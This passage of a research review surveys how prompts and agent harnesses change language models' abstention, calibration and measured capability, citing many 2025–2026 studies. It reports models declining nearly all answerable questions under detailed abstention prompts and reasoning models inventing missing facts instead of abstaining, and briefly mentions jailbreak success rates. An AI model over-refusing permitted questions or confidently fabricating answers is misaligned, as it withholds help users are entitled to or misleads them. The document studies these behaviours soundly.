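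All of these prompting methods can make a model decline more often both when it should and when it shouldn't. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested questions about indoor scenes, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about an object that wasn't there, and others were about what was on "the white cabinet" when there were several. People declined to answer 91.2% of the unanswerable questions, and the best model declined 42.8%.

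The researchers then added a coarse or a more detailed prompt about abstaining. They tried both in two settings. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from recorded views, and in the other, a different system explored the scene before answering. Since half of the questions were answerable, recall and precision together give the share of answerable questions that the model declined:

| Setting and prompt | Abstention recall | Abstention precision | Answerable questions declined |
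|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded views, no added prompt | 28.6% | 76.9% | 9% |
| Recorded views, coarse prompt | 75.9% | 56.8% | 58% |
| Recorded views, detailed prompt | 61.9% | 60.1% | 41% |
| Exploration, no added prompt | 27.2% | 56.8% | 21% |
| Exploration, coarse prompt | 81.5% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Exploration, detailed prompt | 99.5% | 49.9% | 100% |

With recorded views, the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain stayed at about 60% under every prompt. The prompts changed the model's threshold for answering but did not make it better at judging when to answer. In the exploration setting, the detailed prompt made the system decline 367 of 368 questions.

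*Dr. No* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. Telling models not to guess helped on unanswerable questions but also made them decline answerable ones more often.

Prompting worked better on AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that described when a model should abstain, and it raised abstention recall without significantly reducing precision. Most of the models were larger than the Qwen model in the robot study, and many of the questions were unanswerable from their text alone, which may have made the instruction easier to apply.

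Adding examples to an instruction can make a model abstain more often. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), two models controlling robots abstained in 90.8% and 88.3% of cases when given an explicit policy that allowed abstention. Both abstained most often when the prompt combined the policy with one example for each kind of problem. These rates don't show whether the models also declined tasks that the robots could have done.

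In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that negative examples made a model "over-prudent" on questions about dates. Of the four prompts tested, the one with negative examples produced the most warranted abstentions and the most unwarranted ones. Even positive examples increased the number of "No Answer" replies on the easier set.

This experiment used only Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model that already abstained readily. On a reading test in the same study, without added training, it declined 83% of the unanswerable questions, but only 55% of its abstentions were warranted. Qwen2.5-7B declined 13% of the unanswerable questions, and 91% of its abstentions were warranted. Cautionary examples might help the larger model more, because it starts out less cautious.

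### Few-shot and chain-of-thought without permission

Prompt additions that don't mention abstention have had much smaller effects. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (*Knowing When to Abstain*, 2026) tested models on medical multiple-choice questions with and without an option to abstain. They also removed an important clue from each question to make versions that a doctor might reasonably decline to answer. Adding the option to abstain affected the models' measured uncertainty much more than removing the clue did. Including four solved examples or asking the models to reason step by step barely changed how often they abstained.

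The prompts' wording may have limited any effect. The prompts stated that exactly one option was correct, and the zero-shot version asked for the models' "best effort". For the unaltered questions with an abstention option, none of the solved examples had that option as the answer.

The chain-of-thought result is also weak evidence about written reasoning. The prompt asked for an explanation but added that the model needed to output only the option, so a model that followed the last instruction wrote no reasoning. The researchers also took only a single answer token.

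Human annotators checked 49 questions with missing clues and thought abstention appropriate for 38. The Qwen models tested abstained on five of these and two of the others (71% precision, 13% recall), so their main error was answering when they should have abstained.

Two other studies had conflicting results. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) added a chain-of-thought prompt to several existing methods for deciding when to abstain, and their accuracy fell by 2.6% on average. *CLEAR* (2026) replaced the correct answer to medical questions with "None of the above", and chain-of-thought made most of 17 models more likely to choose that option. Choosing it requires ruling out every other option, and written steps could easily help with that. "None of the above" is also a definite and correct answer, so the result is weak evidence of whether reasoning helps a model recognise that it doesn't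 know.

### Training for reasoning

Training a model to reason had a clearer effect on abstention than prompting it to reason. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved their accuracy.

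The researchers made some of these questions by deleting necessary information from school mathematics problems. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and calculated an answer. When the researchers let one of these models reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of problems and fell on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

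The written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models showed signs of recognising unanswerable questions but failed to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training rewards are responsible. A model rewarded only for correct answers has no reason to decline, like someone taking a test with c = 0.

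The robot study found the same tendency in larger models. The Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B abstained less often than the ordinary version, both on questions it should have declined and on questions it should have answered. Its abstention recall was 21.7%, compared with 31.3% for the ordinary version, and its precision was 91.7%, compared with 87.5%. The smallest Thinking model, with 2 billion parameters, abstained slightly more than the ordinary version of the same size.

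All these reasoning models date from 2025 or earlier. The 24% figure comes from only two of them, so it is a poor estimate for current models, whose developers may have rewarded abstention directly.

### Complexity or content

The evidence suggests that a prompt's content is the main cause of changes in abstention. In Ling and colleagues' test, adding one word removed a third of the answers, while adding four worked examples barely changed abstention in the medical test. In the robot study, the detailed prompt produced fewer abstentions than the coarse one in one setting and more in the other, so more detail did not consistently raise or lower abstention.

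A longer prompt can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. When Zhou, Jin and colleagues added more facts related to the question, their model gave fewer "No Answer" replies. They warn that adding facts may improve the model's answers but weaken its ability to abstain.

How often a model declines to answer seems to depend on what the prompt implies about whether an answer exists, whether declining is acceptable and how bad a mistake would be. A prompt's structure can imply these things without stating them, as the option "Cerulean" did. A separate effect of complexity is hard to rule out, because none of these experiments added neutral text to a prompt without changing what it implied about abstention.

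### Confidence after written reasoning

A system can also withhold a model's answer if it can detect that the model is uncertain, commonly from the probability the model gives to that answer. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* that chain-of-thought makes this probability a less useful signal.

AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so useless confidence scores give an AUROC of 50%. On MMLU, chain-of-thought raised the accuracy of a small DeepSeek reasoning model from 54.6% to 77.4%, but AUROC fell from 71.8% to 64.2%. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 91.6% and AUROC fell from 80.0% to 76.1%.

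With written reasoning, the models became more confident in all their answers, right or wrong. The DeepSeek model tended to give lower probabilities to its wrong answers on a science test when it answered without written reasoning, but when it reasoned first, it gave them probabilities about as high as those for its answers in general. As in Bahuguna's test of Qwen2.5-7B, the model had probably settled on an answer in its written reasoning before it gave the letter.

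Chain-of-thought corrects many errors, and some of the drop in AUROC may instead occur because the errors that remain were always the hardest to detect. A user also sees fewer wrong answers, about 23 in 100 instead of 45 for the DeepSeek model on MMLU, though each is harder to spot.

These figures concern token probabilities, not the confidence a model reports when asked. In the researchers' further tests on factual questions and summaries, chain-of-thought also weakened methods that ask the model to judge its own certainty, but it had less effect on methods that compare several answers.

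### Disagreement between a direct and a decomposed prompt

Comparing a model's answers to direct and more structured prompts can reveal when the model is uncertain. One structured method, decomposed prompting, splits a question into smaller ones. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The decomposed version asks which countries were the founding members, what their capitals are, and which of those capitals is furthest north.

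Nine models received 1,433 such questions directly and in two decomposed forms. One form listed all the smaller questions in a single prompt, along with a few worked examples. The other presented the smaller questions one at a time, inserting each answer into the next question. If the final answer from the decomposed form differed from the direct answer, the system replied "I don't know".

For Llama 3.3 70B on one dataset, this rule caught 90% of the wrong direct answers, compared with 37% when the researchers just asked the model whether it was sure. The published scores imply that the rule also rejected about 8% of the right answers, compared with 11% for the simpler method. The rule therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, rather than only abstaining more often.

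However, the decomposed prompt was much more accurate for this model than the direct prompt, at 72.3% against 45.5%. Part of the rule's success came from comparing a weak answer with a better one, and a user would then do better to take the second answer than to abstain. People had also checked every decomposition, so the model didn't have to plan the steps itself.

This objection doesn't apply to the strongest models in the study, which gained little or no accuracy from decomposition. In a sample of cases where their direct and decomposed answers disagreed, both were wrong 67% of the time, so abstaining was usually better than choosing either one. On easier datasets, the rule would rarely have discarded right answers. It would have discarded about 2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right direct answers on one of these datasets, compared with about 15% on the hardest dataset.

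The researchers compared the disagreement rule with a prompt containing 15 examples, four of which paired a question the same model had got wrong with the answer "I don't know". They scored each method by F1 for detecting wrong direct answers. On HotpotQA, GPT-5.1 scored 0.70 with the disagreement rule, 0.58 with the examples and 0.51 when asked whether it was sure. Changing how the model reaches its answer exposes some errors that repeating the same prompt does not. Self-consistency over eight direct answers had high precision but missed most errors, probably because the model repeated them.

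The disagreement rule fails when both routes lead to the same wrong answer. This happened often enough for GPT-5.1 on CRAG, another set of factual questions, that asking "Are you sure?" did better, with an F1 of 0.66 against the rule's 0.53. Abstaining when either method indicated doubt gave an F1 of 0.75. The disagreement rule also uses more than five times as many tokens as a direct answer, though slightly fewer than self-consistency with eight samples.

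## Why a little structure can help where more does not

In Madhwal and colleagues' study, splitting questions into smaller ones helped Llama 3.3 70B far more than it helped the strongest models. One possible explanation for this and many of the other reversals is that structure helps when it supplies something the model lacks, such as the answer format, the meaning of the labels or a method it wouldn't have used, but hurts when it replaces something the model already does well.

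### What the hypothesis predicts

Let a be the model's accuracy without the added structure, s the share of its wrong answers that the structure corrects, and h the share of its right answers that the structure spoils. Then

gain = (1 − a) × s − a × h

Suppose a checklist corrects 30% of any model's wrong answers and spoils 3% of its right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 13.5 points, one that starts at 80% gains 3.6, and one that starts at 95% loses 1.4. The checklist helps models that start below s / (s + h) and hurts those that start above it, where s is the share of wrong answers it corrects and h is the share of right answers it spoils. In this example, that threshold is 91%.

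A prompt can therefore help a weak model and hurt a strong one simply because the strong model has more right answers that the prompt could turn wrong. The hypothesis is the stronger claim that s is large only where the model lacks what the prompt supplies, and that h grows where the prompt replaces a good method.

On a familiar task, a strong model should need at most the output format, and a prescribed method may lower its accuracy. On an unfamiliar task, the same model should still benefit from definitions and examples, because it can't infer a dataset's own conventions from general ability. A weaker model should benefit from a method even on familiar tasks, provided it can follow one. If it can't, s is close to zero. Models of intermediate ability should therefore gain the most, because they can follow the structure and still need it.

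A fair test has to establish what the model lacks before trying the prompts, for example by asking it to define the labels. Otherwise the explanation can become circular, because whatever helped can be said to have been missing. The hypothesis would be weaker if definitions helped models that already knew them as much as models that didn't, or if irrelevant text did as much harm as a competing method.

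### Five prompts on three legal tasks

Vaddi (2026), in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, tested seven small open-weight models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one task, the models decided whether a contract clause supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. In another, they picked the court holding (a ruling on a point of law) that belongs in a gap in a judgment, from five options. The last task was to name every article of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state had violated. Two of the prompts added related passages, which a program found by keyword or by similarity of meaning. The nine models' average accuracy was:

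| Prompt | Contract clauses | Court holdings | Human rights | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 57.0% | 53.7% | 4.9% | 38.5% |
| Few-shot, three examples | 60.8% | 53.2% | 5.1% | 39.7% |
| Chain-of-thought | 65.5% | 37.7% | 1.1% | 34.8% |
| Passages found by keyword | 62.7% | 45.6% | 3.1% | 37.1% |
| Passages found by meaning | 61.9% | 45.0% | 3.6% | 36.9% |

Few-shot prompting had the best mean and never came last, though it beat direct answers by only 1.2 points and ranked fourth of five on contract clauses.

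Chain-of-thought raised accuracy on contract clauses by 8.5 points on average, but more than half of that came from one model, Nemotron-9B, which rose from 10.1% to 54.4%. Guessing would have scored 33%, so its direct answers must often have failed for reasons other than legal ability, and Vaddi found that many of its replies contained no readable label. The other eight models gained 4.0 points on average. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-A3B, which already scored about 76%, gained less than 2. This fits the hypothesis, although the weakest model mainly lacked a usable answer format.

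On court holdings, chain-of-thought lowered the accuracy of seven models, including Qwen2.5-7B from 64.9% to 27.7%. The two exceptions had the lowest direct scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 34.3% to 53.7%, and Nemotron stayed at the 20% expected from guessing. The scoring method is a simpler explanation for this pattern than a good method being displaced in the stronger models, though the pattern also fits displacement. If a reply contained several valid labels, the scoring program took the first one, and a model that works through five options will often mention A first. Vaddi also cut these replies off at 512 tokens. The drop is therefore poor evidence about legal reasoning, for the same reason as the losses in the medical exam study by Sadanandan and Behzadan.

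Prompts with examples also did well where the labels came from an official scheme. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tried twelve prompts on four older models that rated software vulnerabilities under a US government framework. Prompts with examples generally did best, and those whose examples included explanations reached an F1 of 0.75.

### Compact and multi-stage prompts

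*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ten prompts for moral judgement on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Most were compact, such as one that gave the model a role and another that showed it five solved cases. Two had several stages. Self-Correct had the model revise its own answer, and Thought Experiment took it through a longer deliberation.

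The competence score below averages results on three judgement tasks, and the refusal score is higher when a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Each score runs from 0 for the worst result in the study to 1 for the best, so a competence score of 0.14 doesn't mean 14% accuracy.

| Prompt | Competence | Refusal | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot with reasoning | 0.967 | 0.686 | about 1,200 |
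| Few-shot | 0.948 | 0.695 | about 1,200 |
| Role | 0.934 | 0.636 | 572 |
| Self-Correct | 0.143 | 0.500 | 5,765 |
| Thought Experiment | 0.136 | 0.647 | 12,487 |

The compact prompts scored slightly higher than a plain zero-shot prompt, which had a competence of 0.847, while the multi-stage prompts scored much lower. On short dilemmas, the multi-stage prompts were also worse calibrated, meaning the models' stated confidence was further from their real accuracy. GPT-4.1 did best with a prompt that asked for a brief plan and then an answer, reaching 96% accuracy with an average calibration error of about 3 points.

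The researchers tested stability by making small edits to the dilemmas. With a role prompt, GPT-4.1 lost only about 1.5 points on the edited versions. One edit replaced the shampoo put in a woman's coffee with sugar. The role prompt led to the correct verdict that this is acceptable, while Self-Correct led to the wrong one. Under Self-Correct, Claude's accuracy was 9 points higher on the edited dilemmas, but only because it had done badly on the originals.

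Gemini's results fit the prediction about familiar and unfamiliar tasks. On the short dilemmas, it scored 93% with no examples, about as well as with any other prompt. On disputes from a Reddit forum, where users assign blame with five labels, it scored 60% with examples and reasoning and 49% with its next-best prompt. The examples may have shown Gemini how the forum uses its labels. They came from the same dataset as the test questions, so the benefit could be smaller on disputes from elsewhere.

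More stages sometimes improved resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to help with something harmful. Thought Experiment cut the jailbreak success rate on GPT-4.1 to 16%, compared with 30% for the role prompt.

The researchers tested the multi-stage prompts on 50 to 100 short dilemmas and the compact ones on 850 to 1,700. They compared prompts on shared questions, so the difference in competence is probably real for these templates. But each method had only one template, and a better self-correction prompt might score much higher.

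### Rules that helped GPT-4o but not GPT-5

In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) gave OpenAI models GSM8K problems under three prompts. The first contained only the problem, and the second asked for step-by-step reasoning. The third, a constrained prompt, told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships given, avoid outside common sense, show every step, and write "Final Answer:" before its answer.

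| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Constrained | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

Khan argues that the rules stopped GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions but made GPT-5 too literal. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests twice with the step-by-step prompt, but not with the rules. In another problem, a girl sells lemonade at $2 a cup on Monday and "at the same price" on Tuesday. Under the rules, GPT-5 called this ambiguous and gave no total.

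The GPT-4o result is weak evidence. The constrained prompt got four more questions right, and even if those were the only questions on which the two prompts' results differed, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. One of the printed errors is also doubtful. GPT-4o continued the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 with 17, which fits the differences of 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the answer key gives 18.

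On the full test, GPT-5 made 31 more errors with the constrained prompt than with the step-by-step one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It did equally well with the constrained prompt and with the problem alone, so the added rules cancelled the benefit of step-by-step reasoning but did no further net harm. The scoring program looked first for "Final Answer:", which only the constrained prompt requested. This should have favoured the constrained prompt, so its lead on GPT-4o is less certain and its loss on GPT-5 more convincing. It is unclear which model Khan tested as GPT-5, because the version name given is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

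In *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a study of simulated teaching, about 300 lines of detailed rules similarly helped a weak model but pushed a strong one below its baseline. The study changed several prompts together, so the effect can't be attributed to any one of them.

### Agent harnesses

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, usually with tools. Its harness is everything around the model, including the prompts, tools, memory and the code that connects them. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) gave six models 24 small file-editing and checking tasks with three versions of the prompt. The light version contained little more than the task. The balanced one added a four-step process and a list of allowed files. The strict one added six stages, success criteria and instructions for checking the work.

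| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, reasoning on | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.7% | 4.2% | 20.8% |

Qwen3.5 2B needed some structure but did much worse with more. Cho ran each combination only once, but a change from 0 to 14 and back to 1 correct task out of 24 is far too large to be chance. Qwen3.5-122B's results differ by at most four tasks, which could easily be noise.

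All 18 of Gemini's failures under the longer prompts were format errors. It still completed every file edit and repair, but on tasks that required reading files and replying in a fixed data format, its score fell from perfect to zero under the strict prompt. Cho suggests that the process instructions led it to describe its work instead of returning only the data. If so, the added structure stopped the model from using a format it already produced correctly, and its ability to solve the tasks may not have changed.

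Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, tested which models gain most when another model improves their harness. The improving model read records of earlier attempts and wrote reusable instructions called skills, and on one benchmark it also revised prompts and memories. The table gives each model's score with the original harness and with the best of the improved ones:

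| Model | Software repair | Tool use | SkillsBench (mixed tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% to 8.0% | 3.6% to 4.6% | 0.0% to 5.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% to 40.0% | 25.0% to 29.3% | 4.7% to 5.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% to 42.0% | 28.0% to 35.0% | 0.0% to 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% to 68.4% | 42.4% to 46.0% | 5.8% to 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% to 76.0% | 54.0% to 57.2% | 24.4% to 27.9% |
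| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% to 76.8% | 61.0% to 64.6% | 25.6% to 31.4% |

Mid-strength models gained most on software repair and tool use. The weakest model had the most room to improve but rarely used what it was given. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its attempts and followed it in 14% of those, or under 4% of all attempts. Opus loaded and followed a skill in 72% of its attempts. Qwen3-32B also followed the instructions less closely as it worked. Its adherence score fell from 0.52 just after loading a skill to 0.13 at the end, while Opus's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

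The pattern is less clear on SkillsBench, where Qwen3-32B gained as much as Opus. Each gain is the largest from three harnesses written by different models. Reporting only the largest gain inflates all the figures and hides any harness that lowered performance.

### Smaller gains for stronger models

A strong model has fewer errors left to correct, so structure can add fewer points even when it removes a similar share of the errors. In *PRIME* (2026), a study of algorithmic problems, worked examples added 11.7 points for a model with 8 billion parameters, 4.6 for one with 30 billion and 2.3 for one with 120 billion. The examples removed 42%, 45% and 39% of the errors each model made without them. In the formula above, s barely changed while a increased.

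*Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) reports a similar result for agents. A better harness raised a Qwen model from 29.2% to 78.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 84.4% to 93.6%, removing 69% and 59% of their failures. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), a full harness called OpenHands beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet. The gain may also be smaller with Claude 4 Sonnet partly because the newer model had fewer tasks left to fail.

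The gains Lin and colleagues report are still largest in the middle after this adjustment. On software repair, the improved harness removed 24% of Qwen3-235B's failures, 10% of Opus's and 5% of Qwen3-32B's.

### Elaborate procedures that help strong models

Several studies from 2026 contradict the rule that stronger models need less structure. *The Harness Effect* (2026) compared two harnesses across six models and eight abilities. The more structured harness improved performance in 30 of the 48 model-ability combinations and worsened it in 7. All 7 declines were in the three smaller models. *InterveneBench* (2026) tested models on designing studies of social policies. A procedure with several cooperating agents improved scores by 15% to 25% for every model, including GPT-5.1. Generating six answers and keeping the one the model was most confident in used about as many tokens but improved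 scores by 6% to 9%.

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), each model rewrote its own harness, and the stronger model in each family gained more. GPT-5.6 Luna's average fell by 9.2 points, mainly because of how its new harness shortened the record of earlier steps. These results reflect how well a model designs structure as well as how well it uses it. Such losses may be avoidable. *Self-Harness* (2026) kept an edit only if it passed a check for lost performance, and all nine combinations of model and benchmark improved.

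What the structure does seems to matter more than how much of it there is. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 write code to filter its own search results raised its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 45.3% to 61.6%. This change gave the model a tool without prescribing how to use it. *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks*, a blog post about the company's work, reports that Anthropic also removed a step that divided long programming jobs into stages, because Opus 4.6 could stay on course without it.

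These results are compatible with the supply-or-replace hypothesis, but none of the studies measured in advance what its models lacked. The most direct evidence of replacement comes from Ariel and colleagues, whose answer-only examples nearly stopped models from reasoning unprompted. Models that lost more of this reasoning tended to be those in which the examples hurt under one baseline and helped under the other, with a rank correlation of 0.44. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that even irrelevant added text made reasoning models reason for less time, and that asking for more effort didn't fully restore the lost reasoning. This suggests a cruder mechanism, in which a long prompt could displace a model's reasoning whatever the prompt contains.

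### Complexity and computation

Researchers have no agreed scale for a prompt's complexity. In *Incorporating Token Usage into Prompting Strategy Evaluation*, Sypherd, Petrov and colleagues (2025) propose classifying methods by how their token use grows. It is constant for a plain question and for zero-shot chain-of-thought, grows with the number of examples for few-shot prompting, and grows with the number of examples times the number of sampled answers for self-consistency. In their tests, going from a plain question to few-shot chain-of-thought took about 65 more tokens per extra point of accuracy, and going from there to a vote over ten answers took about 6,700.

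This measure tracks cost well but provides little evidence about the hypothesis. It puts "Let's think step by step" in the same class as a plain question, though the phrase can change the model's whole method. Khan's prompt is short but contains five separate instructions, any of which could have caused the effect.

Elaborate methods also tend to use more computation, which can account for their gains. In the 96 comparisons that *PACE* (2026) collected, several agents did 0.7 points worse on average than one agent with the same number of thinking tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that, for models with up to 7 billion parameters, two methods in which a model reviews its own work did worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens. But in *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), structured discussion between agents improved clinical predictions, while self-consistency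 hardly improved them with a similar amount of computation.

Equal budgets are hard to enforce. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a thinking budget of 100 tokens. A sequence of agents scored 46.2% and a single agent 33.3%, but the sequence wrote 527 visible words and the single agent only 138. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored higher, at 55.1% compared with 50.7%. Unequal computation is a weaker objection when the elaborate method loses. In Thomas and colleagues' study, the multi-stage prompts did worse than the compact ones even though they used roughly five to twenty times as many tokens.

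### Adding one element at a time

A better experiment would start with a plain prompt and add one element per step. For the contract task, the sequence could be:

1. The clause and the question.
2. The output format.
3. Definitions of the three labels.
4. Three solved examples.
5. A request for written reasoning.
6. A prescribed order of reasoning steps.
7. An instruction to check and revise the answer.

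Before the test, the evaluator would ask each model to define the labels and would also record how it solves similar problems without help. If the hypothesis is right, step 3 should help mainly the models that gave wrong definitions, and step 6 should hurt mainly those whose own method was better than the prescribed one. Step 6 should do little harm if it describes the model's own method instead.

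Every step needs a control with neutral text of the same length, to separate the effects of content and length. The checking step also needs a control that uses the same number of tokens on repeated answers. The evaluator should test every version in several wordings, leave ample room for the reply, and score it with a program that reads only the final answer. Corrected and spoiled answers should be counted separately, since the hypothesis makes different predictions about s and h.

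The order of the steps can still mislead, because elements may depend on each other. Here is an invented example:

| | No checking step | Checking step |
|---|---|---|
| **No definitions** | 70% | 68% |
| **Definitions** | 74% | 80% |

The checking step seems to lower the score by 2 points when it is added first, but it raises the score by 6 when it is added after the definitions, perhaps because the model then has something to check against. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) found a real case of this kind when it added seven elements to a prompt for a very small model. Accuracy fell after some of the later additions, but the last one brought the largest gain, which an evaluator who stopped at the first fall would have missed.

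Removing one element at a time from a full prompt has the same weakness, as *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) warns after finding two elements whose effects overlapped. Testing every combination avoids the problem, but four elements require 16 prompts. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a design that needs only eight. It separates each element's effect from the joint effects of pairs, but it can't fully separate those joint effects from one another.

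The number of questions matters as much as the design. If a prompt element switches 6% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, an evaluator needs about 1,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a net effect of 2 percentage points. Khan's comparison on GPT-4o used 100 questions, and Cho's used 24 tasks.

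## What a score under one prompt shows about a model's capability

Most readers of a test result want to know what the model can do, and a score under one prompt is only indirect evidence of that. A plain prompt can make a capable model look weak, as it did with PaLM on GSM8K. An evaluator can also overstate a model's ability by trying many prompts and reporting the highest score.

### Inferring ability from success and inability from failure

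If a model answers correctly under some prompt, and nothing but ability explains the correct answers, then it can do the task under those conditions. But the model may have guessed or seen the answers in training, the scoring program may have made mistakes, or the prompt may have given the answers away. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, which describes testing practice at the UK's AI Security Institute, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that anyone could reach 100% by putting the correct answers into the prompt.

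The argument from failure also has two premises, that the model failed under some prompt and that it would have succeeded if it had the ability. The second premise is about the elicitation, and it is much harder to support because a missing format instruction, a low token limit or a misleading example can make a capable model fail.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it. If the model has the ability, the test brings it out with probability e. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is

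(1 − e) / (2 − e)

With e at 90%, this is 9%. With e at 50%, it is 33%, so the failure is fairly weak evidence. Failures on three different prompts that each succeed half of the time, independently of one another, would lower it to 11%. But if all three prompts share the same fault, such as a token limit that is too low, the second and third failures leave the figure at 33%.

A success under one prompt therefore outweighs a failure under another. The highest well-measured score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because an untried prompt might score higher.

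### Elaborate prompts as tests of ability

It is tempting to treat the most elaborate prompt as the most generous test, and to conclude that a model that fails even then must lack the ability. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, provide a good counterexample. They tested six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods, starting from the standard prompt of HELM, a public benchmarking suite. Two of the methods were automatic searches. BFRS tries random sets of up to three worked examples, and MIPROv2 searches for a combination of instructions and examples. These are four models' scores on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

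| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 76.3% | 77.1% | 64.7% | 44.9% |
| Same instruction, new layout | 77.7% | 78.4% | 62.7% | 41.7% |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 79.7% | 76.2% | 68.5% | 66.2% |
| Searched examples (BFRS) | 80.1% | 76.5% | 68.5% | 68.6% |
| Searched instructions and examples (MIPROv2) | 80.6% | 76.1% | 56.5% | 68.6% |

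The most elaborate method gave Claude its highest score and Llama its lowest, 12 points below plain chain-of-thought. For this benchmark, the search compared candidate prompts on only 35 questions, so it could easily have settled on a poor one. An evaluator who ran only that method would have ranked Llama 12 points below the much smaller Qwen3 4B, although the two models' best scores were about equal.

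The choice of prompt also changed the order of the strongest models. With HELM's standard prompt, o3-mini scored slightly higher than Claude, but with chain-of-thought prompting, Claude led by 3.5 points. When Aali and colleagues used each model's best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

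### Typical, best-found and obtainable performance

"What the model can do" may refer to any of three quantities:

- **Typical performance** is what ordinary users get with ordinary prompts, averaged over prompts and attempts.
- **Best performance found** is the highest score the evaluator reached with any method, measured on questions that played no part in choosing the method.
- **Obtainable performance** is the most that a determined user could get out of the model with any prompt, tool, number of attempts or further training that user can afford.

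An evaluator can measure the first two but has to estimate the third, which is at least as high as the second if the user has the same resources. The gap can be wide. According to research cited in the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, elicitation techniques help about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training.

Repeated attempts show how far typical and obtainable performance can diverge even with one prompt. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) calls the chance of a correct answer in a single attempt accuracy, and the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts capability. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, independently, its capability on that problem is

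1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. This helps someone looking for a flaw in a program, who can run each attack to see whether it works, but not a patient who receives 100 different diagnoses and can't easily tell which is right. Counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds is also useless for multiple-choice tests, since a model that guesses randomly among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

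The same average score can result from very different kinds of failure. In an example from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), a model attempts each of ten tasks four times and at first solves nine of them every time. In one changed setting, it solves six tasks every time and the other four never. In another, it solves nine tasks at least once but none on all four attempts. The average score could be 60% in both changed settings. The model has lost the ability to do three tasks in the first, but only its reliability in the second, where more attempts or a better prompt might restore its score.

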